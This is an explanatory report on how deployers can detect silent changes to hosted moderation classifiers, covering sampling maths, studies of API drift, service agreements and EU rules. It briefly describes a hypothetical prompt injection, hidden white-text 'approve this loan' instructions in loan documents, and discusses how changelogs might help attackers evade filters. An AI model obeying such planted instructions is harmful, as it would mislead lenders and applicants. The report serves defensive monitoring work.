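Suppose an update changes the verdict on a share p of a product's messages, and the control set contains n messages drawn at random from the product's traffic. Each item keeps its verdict with probability 1 − p, so all n keep theirs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed verdict, that probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

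n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of verdicts changed | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The rule works only if the items are a random sample of the messages the deployer cares about. A set of 299 insults made up by a developer may miss a change that affects 1% of real messages, because users write about other things.

A purely random set is also inefficient, because most messages on an ordinary forum score close to zero and few updates will change their verdicts. Suppose that 5% of messages score close to the threshold, and an update changes the verdict on a fifth of those and on nothing else. The update has changed 1% of all verdicts, so a random set needs 299 items to detect it, compared with 14 for a set drawn only from messages near the threshold.

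Research on language models supports the use of borderline items. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) searched for prompts on which a model's two likeliest first words are almost tied. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it gives one answer where it used to alternate between two. With five such prompts, sent three times each, the test reached an AUROC of 0.9 at telling changed models from unchanged ones. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best other method that used only the model's text reached 0.61.

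However, borderline items make a change look larger than it is. If a fifth of them get a different verdict, a much smaller share of users' messages will too. A deployer can therefore keep about 300 random items to estimate the effect on users and perhaps 100 borderline ones as an early warning.

Comparing scores as well as verdicts helps detect small changes, because an update that slightly raises every score changes the verdict only on items that were just below the threshold. Small changes are harder to see with Azure's filter, which returns a few severity levels instead of a fine-grained score.

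The deployer should also send the control items in the same form as live messages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents to harmless queries changed input guardrails' verdicts in about 14% of cases. If a product sends its guardrail a question together with five documents, a control set of bare questions does not test the guardrail on the kind of input it receives in live use.

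### Separating a change from noise

Some classifiers give slightly different scores to the same text on different calls. Suppose an unchanged classifier flips each item's verdict on 0.5% of calls. A deployer who tests 299 items each day and treats any changed verdict as a sign of an update will then get a false alarm on 78% of days.

The remedy is to score the whole set repeatedly before relying on it, for instance 20 times over a week, and record the normal variation. This example averages about 1.5 flips per run. If flips occur independently, six or more will appear in only about one run in 220, so six would be a reasonable alarm level. The higher level makes the set less sensitive, but an item that an update has pushed over the threshold tends to stay there, whereas a random flip usually reverses the next day. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 language-model endpoints for 23 days,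 they counted only changes that lasted at least four days and found eight. One matched a changelog entry from the host Together AI, which had redirected a Mistral model's name to a different, larger model.

A deployer can also test a single item by scoring it several times each week and comparing the scores with a permutation test, which requires no assumptions about the shape of the noise. Suppose a text scores 0.58, 0.59 and 0.60 one week and 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65 the next. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, and two of them separate the scores this completely, so chance alone would produce such a split 10% of the time. With five calls each week, the chance of a complete split falls to 2 in 252, or 0.8%.

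### A control set in practice

The closest published example of a control set for a hosted guardrail is the AI Watchman project. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent 3,121 Wikipedia articles to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week, using a fixed revision of each so that later edits could not affect the results. The endpoint flagged 2.4% of the articles, mostly for violence. One flagged article was a biographical article that described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and their daughter.

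Dai and colleagues describe the endpoint as constant between public updates, but also report that it gave inconsistent verdicts on 92 articles (2.95%). That is more than the 75 or so articles it flagged on average, which seems a lot for noise. They had also run the articles through OpenAI's older text-moderation model, so some of the 92 may be disagreements between the two models. A log with the model name and score beside each verdict would show whether they are, which can't be determined from the published totals.

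The project sent each article once per round, which can give misleading results for borderline texts. When GPT-4.1, a language model the project also monitored, began refusing to repeat some articles about abortion, the researchers reran several of them 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular rounds.

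If a provider won't confirm which version was running, a deployer can also use an archive of saved scores to identify it. For example, OpenAI's legacy alias gave no date for the model behind it, but Dai and colleagues could date its results to July 2024 because its outputs matched some that other researchers had recorded earlier.

### Early studies of commercial classifiers

Systematic work on this problem began before language models became common products. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested commercial services for recognising speech, facial emotion and the sentiment of reviews on the same data in spring 2020 and spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset, sometimes for the worse. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by 7% on one set of spoken digits, partly because it had begun to transcribe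 "four" as "five".

Their method estimates changes in the confusion matrix, a table that shows how often each true label receives each predicted label. It divides a labelled dataset into groups by true label and difficulty, then spends more calls on the groups where the service's answers vary most. The ideal number of calls for a group is proportional to its size multiplied by σ, where

σ² = 1 − (the sum of the squared shares of each predicted label)

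σ is 0 if the service gives every item in a group the same label, in which case a few calls are enough, and about 0.71 if it splits the group evenly between two labels. To reach the same accuracy, this method needed between 1,100 and 10,300 calls, compared with 15,200 to 20,800 for ordinary sampling. It reduces the number of calls but not the amount of labelling, because it starts from an already labelled dataset. The saving therefore matters less for a free service such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

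A larger study followed. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, published 1,761,417 predictions that commercial services had made between 2020 and 2022. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. Two of the study's measures suit a control set well:

- prediction overlap: the share of items that receive the same prediction on both dates;
- confidence movement: the average change in score among the items whose prediction stayed the same.

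Comparing accuracy alone would have missed much of the change. On one set of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy rose by 4% between 2020 and 2021, but 20.6% of its predictions were different, so the update had introduced new errors while fixing old ones. Microsoft's accuracy on the same recordings fell slightly, but its confidence rose by 31.7%. After that update, a deployer who sent only low-confidence recordings to a human would have sent fewer, despite the lower accuracy.

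These results are several years old and concern other kinds of classifier, so they don't show how often moderation services change today. Perspective's scores fell between 2020 and 2023, which is better evidence that a moderation service can drift this far.

### Newer methods for language models

Recent research mostly asks whether a host is serving the language model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from two sources and measured how similar the answers were, position by position. Their test statistic is

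(similarity within sample A) + (similarity within sample B) − 2 × (similarity between A and B)

The test compares two samples of answers using a statistic that is close to zero if both come from the same model. In simulations, it detected compressed and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. On real services in summer 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. A deployer can use the same test to compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones.

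*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to detect changes. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its possible first words, on a logarithmic scale. These log probabilities vary between identical calls, so the researchers compared each 24-hour average with the next and flagged a change only when the difference far exceeded that endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents per endpoint a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

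The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so most of the 37 suspected changes remain unconfirmed. The method also works only where the service returns log probabilities. On one large gateway, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned them.

Other tests depend on features that a moderation classifier lacks. *KBF* (2026) asks a model questions at the edge of its knowledge, where a cheaper substitute is likely to answer differently. Across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have been worthwhile for a host, with no false alarms in 16 controls. A classifier that returns thirteen harm scores can't answer such questions. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that compares each answer with about 100 from a local copy of the model. Nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of omni-moderation, but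 a deployer who calls Llama Guard through a host could run a local copy and compare the verdicts directly.

The table shows how far each method carries over.

| Method | If the service returns scores | If it returns only flags |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction overlap and confidence movement | Works | Overlap only |
| Change in the confusion matrix | Works with labelled items | Works with labelled items |
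| Comparison of two samples | Works, with scores in place of text | Weak, since it compares only flag rates |
| Log probability tracking | The statistical approach works on scores | Doesn't work |
| Borderline prompts | Works, as items near the threshold | Works, as items whose flag varies between calls |
| Knowledge questions | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Comparison with a local copy | Only for open-weight classifiers | Only for open-weight classifiers |

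### Checking every day without false alarms

A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that avoids this problem. It works like a series of bets that the scores have changed. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and the test raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

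A simplified version for a moderation classifier bets that scores have risen. For each item, the deployer multiplies the stake by

1 + 0.4 × (new score − old score)

If every score has risen by 0.1, the stake grows by 4% per item and passes 20 after 77 items. If the scores have not changed, the stake stays at 1. In the full test, a small neural network learns from earlier items which way to bet.

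The deployer can also set a tolerance, ε, so that trivial changes don't trigger the alarm. The stake is then divided by e^ε after each item. With ε = 0.01, the alarm in this example goes off after 103 items, and with ε = 0.04 it never goes off.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on language models whose safety training they had removed by further training, using Perspective to score the toxicity of the answers. The test caught almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 samples, with a false alarm rate below 5%. A moderation classifier already returns a score between 0 and 1, so the test needs little adaptation. But each bet should use a new item, because rescoring the same 300 texts every day adds little independent evidence. The deployer would need several thousand texts with old scores, each used only once.

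### Is the new version better or worse?

With an unlabelled control set, a deployer can see only that scores have changed. To find out whether misses or false alarms have increased, the deployer needs items labelled as harmful or harmless. Chen and colleagues used labelled Yelp reviews to assess an update to Amazon's sentiment service. They found that the updated service classified more negative reviews correctly, a gain equal to 2.7% of the dataset, but lost 0.6% on positive ones.

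Labelling need not take long, because an item whose verdict stayed the same can't have changed the number of errors. Suppose a deployer scores 10,000 saved messages with the new version and finds that 200 verdicts differ from the old ones. A moderator labels only those 200:

| New verdict | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Now blocked | 90 | 30 |
| Now allowed | 20 | 60 |

The new version misses 70 fewer harmful messages (90 − 20) and wrongly blocks 30 fewer harmless ones (60 − 30), so it is better on both counts. If it had been better on only one, the deployer would have had to weigh one kind of error against the other. These labels measure only the difference between the versions, so to learn the overall rate of misses, the moderator would also have to label a random sample of the other 9,800 messages.

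When only a few verdicts change, they can split unevenly by chance. If ten harmful items change verdict and the new version misses nine of them, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. A seven-to-three split could easily occur by chance.

### What a control set can miss

A random sample may contain no examples of rare harms. If one message in 10,000 threatens suicide, a random sample of 299 messages will probably include none. The deployer has to add such examples deliberately, but can't legally do so for some harms, since possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries. With 59 items for each of OpenAI's thirteen categories, a deployer has a 95% chance of noticing a change that affects 5% of verdicts in any one category. Running all 767 items takes just over three minutes at the free tier's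 limit of 250 requests a minute.

The results also need to be separated by category, because an average over all items can hide an update confined to one category. The overall measure in *DriftGuard* similarly did not show the shift in identity-related harm. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends monitoring thresholds and the sensitivity of each category across model versions.

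A control set in one language can also mislead a deployer about another. *HAPI* reports that Amazon's sentiment service became more confident about English texts and less confident about Chinese ones, so an English control set would have suggested the wrong correction for Chinese texts. A set with 59 items per category in each of ten languages contains 7,670 items and takes about half an hour to run. Somebody who reads each language has to check the items.

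Gradual rollouts are harder to detect. Suppose a provider sends 10% of calls to a new version that changes 2% of verdicts. Each call then has a 0.2% chance of a changed verdict, so the deployer needs 1,497 items instead of the 149 needed after a full switch. If the provider assigns whole accounts to the new version, the deployer may see the entire change or none of it. Chauvin and colleagues describe a comparable problem with language models in 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

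*API-TAIL* (2026) suggests a way to look for partial changes. An ordinary change of settings shifts all of a model's answers a little, whereas a substitute model that handles a fraction of requests produces a few answers that look out of place. To check for this, a deployer can send one borderline text 29 times in quick succession. If 10% of calls go to a new version, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 29 will reach it. Two separate clusters of scores, say around 0.58 and 0.71, would suggest two versions, even though the average score would barely move.

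### A routine for deployers

If the provider offers snapshots, the deployer should request one by name and log both the requested and returned names. If the returned name changes, the deployer doesn't need a statistical test to detect the change. If the reply doesn't identify a version, the main evidence of a change comes from the daily control set.

The log needs to record whether each message was blocked, allowed or unchecked. Suppose a product normally blocks 2% of messages. When a check fails, it lets the message through and records it as allowed. If half the checks fail one afternoon, the recorded block rate drops to 1%, which the deployer may mistake for a sign of a silent update. If the log records unchecked messages separately, the deployer can see that the guardrail still blocked 2% of the messages it checked, and which messages still need to be checked.

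When the control set triggers an alarm, the deployer can rerun it the same day to rule out noise, then check that nobody has changed the product's own settings or upgraded the gateway. If the change is real, the deployer can label the items whose results changed to decide whether to adjust the thresholds.

Before a shutdown, the deployer should score the same live messages with the old and new models on the same day, while acting only on the old model's verdicts. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on four dates about two weeks apart and found that its accuracy at a low reasoning setting ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, although the researchers had changed nothing. A deployer who compared one model's March scores with the other's April scores could mistake that sort of variation for a difference between the models. The deployer should also save the old model's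 scores for the control set.

The last step is to set new thresholds on labelled messages. Suppose a deployer considers a missed violation four times as bad as a wrongful block and tries four thresholds for the new model on 1,000 recent messages:

| Threshold | Wrongful blocks | Missed violations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 5 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 35 | 9 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 24 | 106 |

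A threshold of 0.4 is the best choice because it gives the lowest total when each miss counts as four wrongful blocks. The 1,000 messages must be a random sample, since a set of messages on which the models disagree would contain too many hard cases. The chosen threshold is worth checking on a second labelled sample, and separately for each language and each group that users often mention.

The control set then needs a new baseline and new borderline items. Chauvin and colleagues found that borderline prompts for one language model were hardly more likely than other prompts to be borderline for a different model. The same is probably true of classifiers, so a text that scored just below the old model's threshold may score 0.1 or 0.9 on the new one and no longer give early warning of a change.

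## What contracts, notice policies and rules require

Providers promise notice before shutting down a model, and some give a partial refund if too many calls fail. Neither promise helps much when a classifier keeps returning results but starts scoring text differently. A voluntary US framework recommends monitoring and backups. The EU's AI Act will require monitoring for high-risk systems from December 2027. The EU's DORA regulation already requires financial firms to plan for the loss of important technology suppliers, and it can also require a supplier to warn of a change, depending on the contract's terms.

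### Notice before a shutdown

| Service | Notice | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months | Calls fail |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image generators | At least 3 months | Calls fail |
| OpenAI, previews | As little as 2 weeks | Calls fail |
| Google's Perspective | Almost a year | The service closes |
| Microsoft Foundry, generally available models | At least 60 days | Calls fail or go to a newer model |
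| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days | Calls fail |
| Groq, two guard models | 28 and 23 days | Calls fail |

OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. It gave users of text-moderation six months' notice, but users of omni-moderation may get less, because OpenAI might class it as a specialised model. OpenAI has also given less than six months for general models. On 14 October 2026 it announced, without giving a reason, that it would retire several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Deployers would do well to plan for three months' notice. They can also have their code check the "shutdown_date" field in OpenAI's list of models, which is safer than relying on somebody to read OpenAI's email.

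Microsoft schedules a model's retirement for 18 months after launch, so the email it sends 60 days beforehand is only a reminder. But Microsoft names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model picked earlier might no longer be the best one available. That leaves a deployer three or four months to set new thresholds. Microsoft can also retire a model early for security or compliance reasons.

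Most new models on Bedrock get the longer notice period, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Once that period begins, existing customers may lose access to a model if they don't use it for 15 days. A deployer who keeps a guard model on Bedrock as a backup and calls it only during outages could lose access this way. A weekly test message should prevent that. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least 12 months on Bedrock before retirement.

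### A new classifier under the old name

OpenAI's notice periods apply only when it retires a model. In January 2024 it moved the "stable" moderation alias to a new model on the day of the announcement. The alias kept working, so today's policy would not clearly have required notice of that switch.

Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model are fixed, but does not extend this to the classifiers in Azure's content filter.

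Deployers get better protection if they use a general language model as the guardrail, as some Discourse forums do. When Microsoft retires such a model, it automatically upgrades customers on its Standard service and publishes the schedule in advance. On 31 March 2026 it moved customers from two older versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. If a forum used one of those versions to assess posts, GPT-5.1 would have assessed them from that day, with no change to the forum's code. But Microsoft's policy entitled the forum to at least 60 days' notice, and the forum could have opted out of the upgrade, in which case its calls to the retired model would have failed.

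Some providers offer similar control over classifiers. Microsoft continuously updates the models in Azure Language, a text-analysis service that can find personal details. Requests go to the latest version by default, but deployers can choose another. Oracle also lets deployers choose a version of its guardrails, so there is no technical reason why a hosted classifier can't have a version number.

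### What counts as downtime

A service-level agreement is the part of a contract that states how reliable a service should be and what the customer gets if it falls short. Microsoft (2025) and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) both measure reliability by counting errors.

| | Azure AI Services | Azure AI Foundry Models | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail covered | Azure AI Content Safety, apparently | Only as part of a model call | Only as part of a model call, apparently |
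| What counts as a failure | An error code, such as 5xx | An error code, such as 5xx | Error 500 |
| Unchecked answer with status 200 | Probably not a failure | Probably not a failure | Not a failure |
| Wrong score with status 200 | Not a failure | Not a failure | Not a failure |
| Credit below 99.9% uptime | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Credit below 99% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Credit below 95% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

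Microsoft's definitions leave some doubt about whether Azure's unchecked replies count as errors. The agreement defines an error code as "an indication that an operation has failed" and gives a 5xx status only as an example. A customer could argue that the error object in an unchecked reply is such an indication. But those replies also have status 200, which Microsoft gives as an example of a success code. The agreement measures calls to the model, and the model did answer, so Microsoft has the stronger argument.

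Bedrock's agreement is narrower. AWS last updated it in October 2023, before launching Guardrails, and it covers only Bedrock's "APIs for models". If a guardrail fault makes a model call return error 500, the call counts as a failure. Deployers can also call a guardrail without a model, but the agreement apparently doesn't cover those calls. Read literally, it excludes error 503 too, though AWS can choose to give credits for other problems.

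Under the terms for Azure AI Services, a long outage could earn no credit, because Microsoft's uptime calculation leaves out failed calls that are "continuously repeated" within five minutes of the first error. Suppose a forum sends ten messages a minute to Azure AI Content Safety, and every call fails for one day of a 30-day month. If all the failed calls count, uptime is 96.7% and the forum gets a 25% credit. If Microsoft treats the calls after each first error as repeats, it counts only one failure every five minutes, or 288 in the day, so uptime is 99.93% and the forum gets no credit. It is unclear whether calls about different messages count as repeats.

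### What the credit is worth

If a paid guardrail failed completely for as long as OpenAI's moderation service had elevated errors in November 2025, its uptime for the month would be just below 95%. A customer with a $300 monthly bill would get a credit of $300 under Bedrock's terms and $75 under Microsoft's terms for Foundry models. Neither credit accounts for the cost of reviewing thousands of unchecked messages.

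The customer has to claim a service credit and prove the outage. AWS asks for error logs and the availability in each affected five-minute interval. Microsoft must receive an Azure claim within 60 days. A deployer whose gateway discards failed calls may have no evidence to submit.

With both companies, the credit is generally the customer's only remedy. Microsoft's clause covers "any performance or availability issues" and rules out payment for lost revenue. Neither company would give a credit for a fault like OpenAI's wrong scores of September 2023.

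Service credits are a percentage of what a customer pays, so they don't help users of a free service. Microsoft excludes free and preview services from its service-level agreement. OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Jigsaw's Perspective are both free, and neither OpenAI's retirement policy nor Jigsaw's closure notice contains an uptime commitment.

### A filter with a promise of accuracy

The same Microsoft agreement shows that a provider can promise more. For its email filter, Microsoft gives credits based on how much spam the filter catches and how many legitimate messages it blocks:

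| Legitimate business emails blocked, as a share of all email | Credit |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 250,000 | 25% |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| More than 1 in 100 | 100% |

Microsoft gives email customers credits if its filter wrongly blocks more than one in 250,000 messages in a month, or if it catches less than 99% of spam for over a quarter of the month. If Azure's content filter carried the same promise about wrongly blocked messages, a customer whose product gives a million answers a month would earn a credit once the filter wrongly blocked more than four of them.

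Such a promise is harder to make for harmful content, because people disagree more about whether a joke is hateful than about whether an email is spam, and a deployer's rules may differ from the provider's. Even for spam, Microsoft makes customers accept that the classification is subjective, and excludes email that is mostly not in English. A moderation provider might more easily make a promise about change, such as a credit if more than 2% of verdicts on an agreed control set change without notice.

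### Three sets of rules, one invented case

Suppose a bank builds an assistant that interviews loan applicants and assesses whether they can repay. A hosted classifier checks applicants' uploaded documents for hidden instructions to the assistant, such as "approve this loan" in white text. In March the host installs a new version without telling the bank, and the classifier begins to miss some of these instructions.

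| Rules | Notice from the host | Detection by the bank | A backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Not required | Recommended | Recommended if the classifier is high-risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only if the supplier agreement includes it | Required, through monitoring | Suggested |
| DORA, critical or important functions | Required if the change could affect agreed service levels | The contract must allow monitoring | Required, through an exit plan |

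**NIST's 2023 framework** recommends that organisations have contingency processes for failures in third-party data or AI systems that they consider high-risk (GOVERN 6.2). It also recommends that they regularly monitor the risks of third-party resources and document their controls (MANAGE 3.1). A daily control set would be a good way to follow MANAGE 3.1, but a yearly review might also satisfy it, and could miss the March change for months. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI adds that organisations should test their fallback arrangements, which can include manual processing. For the bank, manual processing could mean having staff read the documents.

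**The EU AI Act** treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. An ordinary forum or shop assistant is not high-risk, so the Act's high-risk rules don't apply to most products that use hosted guardrails. The Act also uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from the guardrail industry. A bank that builds a loan assistant and uses it under its own name is the provider of that system, and the company that hosts its guardrail classifier is a third-party supplier.

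Article 25 requires the bank and the host to have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could reasonably include notice of new versions, but the Act does not mention it. The exemption for suppliers covers tools under a free and open-source licence, so a host is not exempt merely because it charges nothing. A small company has little chance of negotiating special terms with a large host.

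Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to faults. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as optional ways to achieve this. Article 72 also requires the bank to monitor its system after launch. If the March change affects the bank's compliance and the bank did not plan for it, the whole system may need a new assessment, whether or not the bank knows about the change.

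These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments made in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

**DORA**, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Its strictest rules cover technology that supports "critical or important" functions, which probably include lending. Under Article 28, a bank must have a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier of such technology. The plan must allow for a decline in service quality as well as complete failure. For a guardrail, this means having a second classifier ready, with thresholds the bank has already tested.

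Under Article 30, the contract must require the host to report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. If those levels cover only uptime, as in the standard agreements from Microsoft and AWS, the March change would not affect them and the host would not have to report it under this clause. The article also requires precise performance targets, so the bank could insist on one for accuracy, such as catching 95% of the hidden instructions in an agreed test. The host would then have to report any new version that might miss that target.

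### How much should a changelog reveal?

Rules and contracts would matter less if providers published their changes. Donoher, the Azure customer whose incident report stopped triggering the filter, feared that another "stealth" change would bring the problem back.

A detailed changelog takes work. A full report on omni-moderation would cover 520 combinations of its 40 tested languages and 13 categories. A provider that updated such a classifier every week and reported on each combination would publish about 27,000 results a year, which most customers would never read.

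Detailed changelog entries can also help people evade a filter. If a provider announces that its classifier now recognises threats written with digits in place of letters, attackers learn that they should try something else, and that the old trick still works on any product using the previous version. Advance notice can be worse because it delays urgent fixes. When a new jailbreak spreads, the provider should fix it the same day, and few deployers would want the fix held back for six months to give them warning.

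These are good reasons to leave out details and sometimes to announce a change only afterwards, but weaker reasons to hide the change itself. An attacker can already test phrasings by sending them to a product, or to OpenAI's free endpoint, and will soon discover which ones work. Publishing a date and version number would give the attacker little extra help, but could save a deployer days of searching its own code.

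Microsoft published a useful note of this kind for Azure Language in February 2026. The service would recognise more phone numbers in all supported languages, and customers did not need to change their API calls. A shop whose assistant started masking order numbers that month would have known to check this update. The note did not include instructions for getting a phone number past the filter.

Cost is a better argument against letting deployers stay on an old version, because the provider has to run two classifiers. An overlap of a few weeks would limit the cost and still give deployers time to compare the two versions.
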